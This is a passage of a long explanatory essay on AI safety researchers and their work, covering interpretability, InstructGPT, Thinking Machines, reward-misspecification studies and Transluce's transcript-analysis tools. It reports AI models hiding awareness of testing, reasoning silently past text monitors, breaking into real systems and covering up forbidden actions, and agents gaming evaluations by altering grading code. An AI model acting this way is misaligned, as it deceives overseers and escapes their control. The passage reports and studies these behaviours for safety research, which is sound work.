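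*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary words instead of with a list of features. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested and did not say so. The training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods.

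On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team announced its own change of direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now gave more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well.

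Lindsey's other reasons concerned the behaviour of recent models. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so a monitor that reads only the text will miss more. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why they had done so. The team now works on monitors that inspect activations and on tracing bad behaviour to its causes.

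The two announcements are similar enough to suggest that complete explanation is out of reach for now, though they are not independent. DeepMind based its case partly on Lindsey's work, and people in so small a field read one another closely. Some OpenAI researchers still argue for the more ambitious goal. I think the incidents are enough to explain the change, because a team with access to a model that has just broken into somebody's computers would be foolish to ignore it. A more cynical explanation is that companies naturally prefer research that produces useful results within 18 months.

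In 2024 Olah told Time that a real understanding of AI systems might let people say when they are actually safe, "or whether they just appear safe". Amodei's 2025 essay set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Less than a month before 2027 began, Lindsey wrote that the team's tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Olah's part in the change is unclear. He said in May 2026 that he led a research team studying the internal structure of models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez called him Anthropic's interpretability research lead in June. Jay still described him as a co-founder in late November. But Lindsey wrote the December announcement, and the paper on natural language autoencoders does not list Olah among its 20 authors. He may have handed over some of the daily direction or been working on something else.

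### Cammarata's objection

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that makes tools for understanding AI models. In October 2026 he argued that he and Olah had misread their evidence. He wrote that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not representing a car there. A well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turned out to detect a V shape that both share.

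Olah blamed InceptionV1's messy last layers on its old design. When he trained versions with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, people could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer. They could interpret almost none in the original.

The results were similar in language models. A neuron can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counted the two directions separately. In Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model whose weights are public, he estimated that about 90 per cent of these directions had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related ones. Many apparently mixed neurons had developed in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need to train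 a second network to separate their functions.

Cammarata deserves some credit for attacking a result he helped establish, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that models are readable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the language-model figures are preliminary.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some of the hostile reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

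Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A person may know what each neuron detects and still not know what the network does with them together, especially when it uses many thousands at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost as good. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

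Neurons already seem useful for simpler purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could also be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

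### How much of this needs a frontier company

Cammarata, his critics at inneratom-ai, and Shone and Dunlap all used models that anyone can download, although Shone and Dunlap's work appeared on Anthropic's website. Cammarata reports similar results in Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with trillions of parameters. No comparable open language model existed when Olah moved to Anthropic. A frontier company still has to train such models, but interpretability researchers no longer have to work for one to study a large, capable model. This weakens the case that Olah's basic research has to be done at Anthropic, even if Cammarata is wrong about neurons.

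Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can also study some of the dangers described in the 2016 paper, including reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, and detectors that need little compute to check for it as a model works.

Lindsey's new priorities are harder to pursue from outside Anthropic, because investigating why a particular Claude model attacked a real system requires that model's activations, which only Anthropic can provide. The same is true of OpenAI's models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while trying to understand break-ins by their own agents, and considered buying the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase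 of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards on site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Goodfire is only partly independent of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic is one of its investors, OpenAI considered buying it, and its best access to a frontier model depends on OpenAI's permission.

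## Schulman at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines

Schulman stayed at OpenAI, which he had co-founded, when Amodei, Olah and Christiano left around the end of 2020. He led the work that produced ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and about six months later he left for Thinking Machines, a startup that sells tools for customising AI models.

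Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that he studied physics at Caltech but found his summer research projects unexciting. He went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience and then switched to machine learning and robotics.

Schulman does not seem to have explained in public why he stayed at OpenAI, but his account of those years suggests that new work on language models gave him a reason to. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him that language models would change everything. After GPT-3, he moved his whole team on to them. Amodei's group had built GPT-3 as its last big project at OpenAI and was leaving as Schulman took up this work.

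### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so customers had to write elaborate prompts with worked examples to get what they wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explained how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to make GPT-3 do what people asked. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team. Leike had also worked on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences. Christiano was a main author of the 2022 paper, though he had moved to ARC by the time it came out. Schulman was a co-author with a smaller part.

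The team hired 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and followed the same three stages as OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 requests. They then trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers to another 33,000 requests. The final PPO stage used 31,000 requests and didn't need contractors to judge the answers.

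Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI warned them that it might train on what they typed. At first the contractors had to invent requests themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely sent it plain instructions.

The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the trained model's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, the trained models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced toxic text about a quarter less often than GPT-3, but they were no less biased.

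This was good news for anyone who wanted companies to take alignment seriously. The work of forty contractors had helped users more than making the model a hundred times larger, and it must have cost far less.

The judges, however, were OpenAI's contractors, rating responses to requests from OpenAI's customers. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained them. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general.

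Training on feedback also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in ordinary text prediction during the last stage of training. The size of this loss matters because a company with competitors is unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes its product worse.

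### From instructions to ChatGPT

Schulman's work on chat grew out of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. He thought the next version should hold a conversation, since people who ask one question usually want to ask another. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. He recalled that when GPT-4 finished training in August, people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. The team later combined its chat data with the instruction-following data, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

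Chat also gave the model a clearer objective. Schulman said that completing a text in a helpful way was a poorly defined task, which confused both the model and the contractors. Most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so contractors could judge the answers more easily and the model behaved more consistently. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned about designers who write down the wrong objective, and here the designers made the objective clearer by choosing a task that people could describe.

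### What a product offers a safety researcher, and what it demands

Researchers with a product can see what people want from a model. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, then compared each resulting model with a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. InstructGPT beat that version 73 per cent of the time, while the models trained on the public collections beat it only 27 and 30 per cent of the time. Almost half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing, so a university group that had only the public collections would have trained its model for the wrong tasks.

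Building a product also reveals faults its designers may not have anticipated. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman's team collected examples, only about 30 as he remembered it, of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things. The model then stopped claiming many other abilities that weren't in the examples.

A product has to please its users, who sometimes like things that aren't good for them. Schulman thought chatbots were long-winded partly because contractors judged one message at a time. A short reply that asks a useful question looks less complete than one that covers every possibility. This is a small failure of oversight, because the contractors reward whatever looks best in the part of the conversation they see.

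The company must also decide whose wishes count. Schulman listed the user, the developer who builds an app on the model, the rest of humanity, and OpenAI itself, which wants to avoid legal trouble. OpenAI was about to publish the Model Spec, a document with examples of how to settle conflicts among them. Schulman's rough rule was that models should mostly be "an extension of people's will" unless this harmed somebody else.

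Schulman, who was leading post-training at OpenAI at the time, also thought frequent releases were safer than rare ones, because each model would be only a little better than the last and companies could slow down if something looked frightening. He said that if AGI came much sooner than expected, the few companies able to build it should agree on limits to training and release. When Patel asked what they would then be waiting for, Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that."

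### The move to Anthropic

By 2024 Schulman was also OpenAI's head of alignment science, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). That August he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years. In a note to colleagues, reposted by Sodium (2024), he wrote that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He hoped to gain new perspectives at Anthropic and work with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most. He called the decision personal and said he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" at OpenAI.

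Leike had left three months earlier and said nearly the opposite. He had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. According to Fast Company, he also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to such work. OpenAI disbanded the team after he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who quit that year, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

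Schulman's account and Leike's could both be accurate, though Schulman had good reason to be polite to a company he had founded. OpenAI needed post-training to make its models usable, so it had a commercial reason to give Schulman's team what it asked for. Leike's team worked on systems that didn't exist yet, and its work brought in no money.

Leike, who had complaints about OpenAI, had already joined Anthropic, and Schulman made the same move without stating any. According to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*, Schulman had been due to take over Leike's post, so OpenAI was offering him more alignment work when he left. His wish for colleagues who shared his interests may be the most informative part of the note, since OpenAI had just lost several such people and Anthropic had gained at least one.

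### Leaving again after six months

Anthropic confirmed in February 2025 that Schulman had left. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company was sad but fully supported Schulman's decision, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). The Decoder reported that he had stayed only five months. Schulman wrote that leaving had not been easy because he had enjoyed the research environment and the people, but that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling", according to The American Bazaar.

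Fortune (2025) learned from two unnamed sources that Schulman was joining a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. The startup had not yet announced its name or a clear product.

Schulman has said that something elsewhere attracted him, but not what it was or whether Anthropic had disappointed him. There is no public evidence of a quarrel over safety. He became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a position with more influence than a newcomer could expect at Anthropic, which already had Kaplan and six other founders. He may also have wanted to work with Murati again. The terms she offered him are not public. The role fits a little awkwardly with his wish for hands-on work, though the chief scientist of a small company can still run experiments.

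Schulman's move to Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is harder to reconcile with his wish to focus on alignment, because the company introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence research and product company". Whether he had changed his mind depends on whether customisation, the company's main idea, counts as alignment work.

### Tinker and Inkling

When Thinking Machines started, it complained that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train frontier AI, and that other people found the results hard to adapt to their own needs and values. It released its first product, Tinker, to a limited group of users in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Users choose an open model, supply the data and write the training procedure. According to Contrary Research, Tinker then runs the job on shared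 machines and handles scheduling and recovery from failures. This lets safety researchers outside the frontier companies retrain a large model without owning the computers, which few could do when Schulman joined OpenAI.

The company soon had trouble keeping its staff. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. A fourth early member, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported that Murati had dismissed Zoph that week, and that she and OpenAI gave different accounts of the circumstances. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures were mostly about money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The other causes they suggested, also unrelated to safety, were a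 shortage of chips and frustration over the lack of products.

Schulman stayed at Thinking Machines, which in July 2026 released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each piece of text. Anyone can download its weights. In *Inkling* (2026), the company admitted that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customisation. The company later released a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

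Inkling could not reliably avoid the letter "e" when told to. As a demonstration, the company asked it to retrain itself never to use the letter. Inkling wrote a training job on Tinker, ran it and checked the result.

### The case for AI that people can customise

Thinking Machines set out its reasons that month in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is local and scattered among many people. A shopkeeper who rearranges the shelves has knowledge that a distant planner or AI model lacks. The company grants that AI can do without such knowledge in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and everyone can see the rules.

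It makes a similar argument about values. If a handful of companies decide the values of all AI, even a well-run company becomes a source of power that others may try to capture. The danger grows if AI does most valuable work alone, because governments and companies would no longer depend on people and would have less reason to care about them. Thinking Machines wants organisations and individuals to train their own values into a model's weights. It argues that prompts change only the surface of a model's behaviour, and that if a prompt could change the deeper behaviour, the model would be easy to attack.

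This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's theory that a careful company makes AI safer by staying among the leaders. Thinking Machines quotes the papal encyclical that Olah helped present in May, which warns against letting a few people determine AI's morality.

### A safety agenda or a product strategy?

Concentrated power is a real danger that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out. As Raji and Dobbe objected, the paper assumed a benevolent designer. A world with many different models would also be less exposed to a fault in any one of them. Schulman was already describing AI as an extension of people's will in 2024, when he was still at OpenAI, so he did not invent the idea to sell Tinker.

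The company has also done some ordinary safety work. Releasing weights is irreversible, and anyone who has them can train away a model's refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company's own researchers trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found them no more useful for weapons or cyberattacks than open models already available. The company also promised grants for safety researchers who use Tinker.

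The commercial explanation is simpler. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025, a large sum for a new company but much less than its rivals spend on computers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common with a state-of-the-art* that "the weights are free, but the customization charges rent." The company says it benefits when its customers make the most of what sets them apart.

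Some details also fit Thinking Machines' business better than its philosophy. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model's safety and technical documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Thinking Machines complains that companies train each new model on the output of their last one, so that everyone gets the same inherited character. Yet according to Axios, the company used data from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that small developers copied other people's models this way to get started.

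Customisation is probably both a safety agenda and a product strategy, but it addresses only part of the safety problem. The company focuses on whose values a model should have, and assumes that training can reliably give a model the values its owner chose. The 2016 paper was about how often this fails. If thousands of customers write their own objectives, many of those objectives will reward the wrong thing, and most of the customers will know less about reward hacking than OpenAI's researchers do.

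The company also hasn't faced a hard decision yet. It justified releasing Inkling largely by the fact that equally dangerous models were already public, an argument that won't work for a frontier model. The company says it might offer such a model only through hosted fine-tuning, where it can monitor users and cut them off. But hosted fine-tuning is also what it charges for, so if it withholds a powerful model's weights, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so for safety or for revenue.

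### What still limits automated research

In September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked Schulman and two other researchers to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Schulman answered that models might still be held back by whatever they did worst. He said that each new model catches up with people in some areas but still has poorer judgement in others or can't check its own work well enough. People are amazed by it, decide it must be AGI, and a month or so later find it a bit stupid. He added that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive.

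His answer suits a company that sells tools for adding human judgement to AI, but he also trains models and sees where they fail. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the next day, partly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. The two views are compatible, since AI can speed up research a good deal while people still have to check the results. Schulman doesn't seem to expect people to do that checking for long. When Patel asked him in 2024 how soon AI would replace him, he said maybe five years.

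## Steinhardt at Berkeley and Transluce

Steinhardt is the only one of the six authors who became a professor. He joined Berkeley in 2019, and his group there studied reward hacking and distributional shift using simulators and public data. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, which he now runs while keeping his university post.

### From Stanford to Berkeley

Steinhardt started university expecting to become a mathematics professor. In his 2021 interview with Imbue, he recalled enjoying a summer of research but wondering what good it did. He tried economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics. In 2011 he settled on machine learning, because he expected AI to have a huge effect within 50 or 100 years and wasn't sure whether it would be wonderful or very dangerous.

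Steinhardt took his doctorate at Stanford. His first topic was how a system should reason with limited computing time, which deep learning soon made obsolete. He then tried to state formally what a program is supposed to do, which proved far too hard, so he asked the simpler question of when people can rely on a piece of software. They can if they know when to expect it to work and when not to. Machine learning doesn't meet this condition, because it is guaranteed to work only on cases drawn from the same distribution as its training data, and nobody can check that by looking at one case.

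He thought the problem was worse for human values than for facts. A system in an unfamiliar situation keeps getting evidence about the world, so it can correct its predictions. But it may get almost no evidence about what people want there, especially if it acts too fast for them to respond.

Steinhardt's thesis was called "Learning from Untrusted Data", according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. One result surprised people because it applied even when most of the data were false. If two-thirds of the training data are fake, and the data split into three equal parts that all look plausible, there is no way to tell which part is genuine. But a learner can train a separate model on each part, and one of the three will be right. Steinhardt admitted that the result's practical value was unclear.

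Before starting at Berkeley, Steinhardt spent four months at Open Philanthropy, two on holiday and six at OpenAI. At OpenAI he tried the Clarity team's visualisation tools on other image classifiers. The visualisations were much easier to interpret for models trained on a full set of images than for those trained on a small one. This made him want to run larger experiments, because many effects don't appear at small scale.

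Steinhardt does not seem to have explained publicly why he chose a university. The closest he comes is in the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, where he says he wants to help with forecasting, alignment and preparing society for AI, "starting from a foundation of basic research". He had arranged the Berkeley job before he went to OpenAI, so he can't have chosen it because of anything he saw there, and six months at OpenAI didn't change his mind. In *AI x-risk reduction*, another researcher, who had just taken a post at Cambridge, listed the usual arguments for industry: more resources, fewer duties besides research, and the chance to influence AGI at the companies likely to build it. The researcher called these good reasons, "but far from definitive".

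### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

Reward hacking suited university research well because researchers could study it in existing simulators. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt asked whether agents exploit a faulty reward more as they become more capable. The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy supported Steinhardt's part of the work.

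The four environments were road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, the researchers defined a true reward, representing what the designer wanted, and at least one flawed proxy. Of the nine proxies, some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some substituted a different measure, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers trained each agent on a proxy, in some cases using Schulman's PPO, and then scored it on the true reward.

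In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows how stopping one car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and every car slows to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stops, the other 20 can drive at 30, and the average rises to (20 × 30)/21, or about 28.6, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

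For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. For four of those, it fell suddenly at a network size where the agent switched strategies. Pan and colleagues called this a phase transition. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Checking that the proxy normally agreed with the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because the two were strongly correlated in most cases.

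The researchers also tried to detect bad strategies automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that people had checked. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on their measure. One detector reached 89 per cent on one task, but all three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one other task.

These were small simulations, and the researchers chose both the proxies and the true rewards. Some of their choices are debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. That counts as a failure only if the patient cares most about cost, as some who pay for their own insulin might. The traffic result is more convincing because no driver wants to be stuck on a ramp indefinitely.

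Since then, reward hacking has spread from simulators to commercial AI agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several testing organisations. Agents have looked up future versions of a codebase to find the fix they were meant to write, returned answers written in advance to suit the test, and altered the evaluation code to report success. These cases support the 2022 warning that capable agents find loopholes, but they don't show whether the ability arrives suddenly, which was the more alarming part of the finding.

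### Measuring distributional shift

Steinhardt's work on distributional shift at Berkeley began with a dispute over what helps image classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures. Some researchers thought nothing did, and others disagreed about what worked. For "The Many Faces of Robustness", Steinhardt's group collected three new benchmarks, which doubled the number available and covered changes of place and time that the old ones had missed. The group then tested seven hypotheses against all the benchmarks. Steinhardt gave most of the credit for his group's datasets to his student Dan Hendrycks, who had been collecting them before Steinhardt arrived.

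Steinhardt defended this sort of measurement by comparing it with climate science, where decades of temperature records showed a trend before the heatwaves came and helped people understand them when they did. He wanted similar records for AI, including records of deception, which he thought nobody had a good way to measure.

Training first on a lot of unlabelled data generally worked pretty well on the new benchmarks, but Steinhardt warned that the benchmarks contained "nothing really weird". GPT-3 then surprised him by how well it handled unfamiliar text. Enough data seemed to overcome much of the problem he had spent his doctorate on.

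This was good news for robustness but awkward for a professor. Steinhardt said that in published studies of scaling, a model's error falls roughly as

error ∝ *N*<sup>−0.05</sup>

where *N* is a resource such as data. To halve the error, a developer must multiply *N* by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Models were then growing about tenfold a year, so he reckoned this would take six years. A company might keep that up for a while, but a university group could not.

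### The 2016 list, revised in 2021

Steinhardt and Schulman returned to the subject of their 2016 paper in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021), which they wrote with Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini of Google. *Unsolved Problems* offered a revised and expanded list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". It divided the list into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which means using AI to make the surrounding world safer for AI.

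| 2016 problem | Place in the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | "Unintended consequences", under alignment |
| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; some of it under proxy gaming and honest outputs |
| Safe exploration | No heading |
| Distributional shift | Rare and extreme events, under robustness; also anomaly detection, under monitoring |

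Safe exploration had mattered most for robots that learn by trial and error. By 2021 large models trained on existing text and images were attracting more attention, which may be why "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" left it out. The paper kept side effects but gave the problem its lowest rating for tractability, meaning that even a large research effort was not expected to achieve much yet. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had illustrated side effects with vases and a simulated room, and the problem had seemed ready for anyone to start on.

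Most of the additions concerned hidden dangers and deliberate misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to look for unintended abilities that appear in large models and for backdoors, which are secret triggers that an attacker plants during training. They thought a model might learn to behave well only when watched, as Volkswagen's cars had done in emissions tests. Anthropic's researchers have since had to correct for models that recognise a test. They also added cyberattacks, although the 2016 paper had left security to others. Hendrycks and colleagues rated defensive cybersecurity work as neglected and very tractable but called the severity of the threat speculative, a description few people would use after the break-ins of 2026.

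"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) discusses organisations more than "Concrete Problems" did. It blames competition for the unsafe design of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, and warns that AI companies and regulators might face similar pressure. This partly answers Raji and Dobbe's complaint that "Concrete Problems" assumed a benevolent designer. The 2021 paper also suggests, in passing, that tools for auditing the AI industry might become a research subject of their own.

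### Why a professor founded Transluce

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024 to build such tools. In their founding letter, *Introducing Transluce*, they wrote that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because safety can conflict with commercial interests. A company's staff can see the model, but the public has to trust that the company lets its staff report what they find. Steinhardt and Schwettmann wanted tools that outsiders could inspect and use, and that relied on AI to read more data than any human team could.

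This explains why Steinhardt did not return to a company. Transluce's appeal for donations, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, suggests why he also needed more than a university. Transluce was seeking $11 million for the year and planned to spend 60 per cent of it on its existing research, including more engineers, ten times the computing budget and a team to maintain its infrastructure. Professors also rely on students, who eventually graduate, and Steinhardt had told Imbue that he would probably stop collecting datasets when Hendrycks left, because no other student would be interested.

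Speed also matters, because a government that has to make a decision next month may not be able to wait for an academic paper. Transluce has advertised for an AI Behavior Engineer who can answer policymakers' questions quickly and judge when work is "good enough to ship". It has also hired people with experience in industry and government. Neil Chowdhury worked on safety at OpenAI, and Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, previously led CAISI.

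Transluce still lacked access to some proprietary models after it was founded. One of the first readers of the letter asked how it would study models such as GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. The founders planned to begin with open models, let the public check their methods, and then take them to frontier companies and governments.

Open models were enough to demonstrate Transluce's tools. Another reader asked Llama, Meta's open model, how many times the letter "r" appears in "berry", and it answered zero. The reader used Transluce's interface for viewing neurons and found active groups related to Indian cities and currency, perhaps because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

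### How Docent reads transcripts

Transluce's best-known tool, Docent, examines what AI agents do. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, writing down its reasoning, running programs and reading the results. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, an overview of the tool, reports that a single transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts, so researchers often look only at the scores.

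According to Transluce's *Docent Agent* and the tool's other documentation, an investigation works roughly like this:

1. The user collects the transcripts, with details such as the model and the score for each run.
2. The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as why a new model does worse than the old one.
3. An AI agent searches the details to find relevant runs, and a language model reads the individual transcripts.
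4. The agent writes a report that cites every run behind each claim, so that the user can check it.
5. To count a behaviour such as cheating, the user first turns the vague word into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding what qualifies. A language model then applies the rubric to every transcript, and people can label some runs themselves for comparison.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. The newer model scored 6.5 percentage points lower on the official leaderboard and 11.4 points lower when Transluce repeated the test. Using Docent, Transluce found a likely cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time on 49 per cent of its runs, compared with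 29 per cent for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit.

The newer model led by 7 points on tasks where neither model ran out of time. This doesn't prove that it was better overall, because leaving out the tasks where a model ran out of time also removes many of the slow ones. But anyone who had read only the leaderboard would have misunderstood why the newer model did worse there.

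### The case for reading the logs

Steinhardt and Stosz wrote the 2026 paper on log analysis with nine others, including researchers from Princeton, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. They argue that a score alone cannot show whether an agent is capable, useful or safe. Their main example is the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer while following the airline's written policy.

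Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models using a strict measure, the chance that an agent completes the same task five times out of five. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of its attempts would do this only about a third of the time, since 0.8<sup>5</sup> is 0.33. The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent completed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models in Docent to judge whether the agents had really been wrong, and checked each task by hand.

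Half of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Agents had therefore averaged 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, which were close to impossible.

The researchers had searched for faults partly among the tasks with the lowest scores, so removing those with faults was bound to raise the average. That would be a serious problem if they had discarded tasks just for being hard, but they identified a specific error in each one, and another team had independently found many of the same errors.

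High scores could also be misleading. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules, for example by giving an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Real customers argue more than the simulated ones, so this is distributional shift in a commercial setting.

The first objection is that designers could write better tests. That would help, but they cannot foresee every shortcut. The second is that success by an unexpected route may show real ability. It may, but a test is supposed to predict what will happen elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. The third is that a language model reading transcripts can be wrong, so its readings would need checking too. The reply is that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing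 the task, and that people can check a sample.

That reply works for ordinary errors, but less well for a model that reasons silently or hides its intentions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has already found that newer Claude models are better at reasoning without writing it down. Log analysis will miss some of what such models are doing, so researchers will also need access to their internal workings.

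Transluce makes a tool for analysing logs, so it has an interest in persuading people to analyse them, but other groups analyse them too. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a rival open-source tool, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) shows researchers how to use transcripts to check a test of 40 hacking challenges.

### Work for governments and companies

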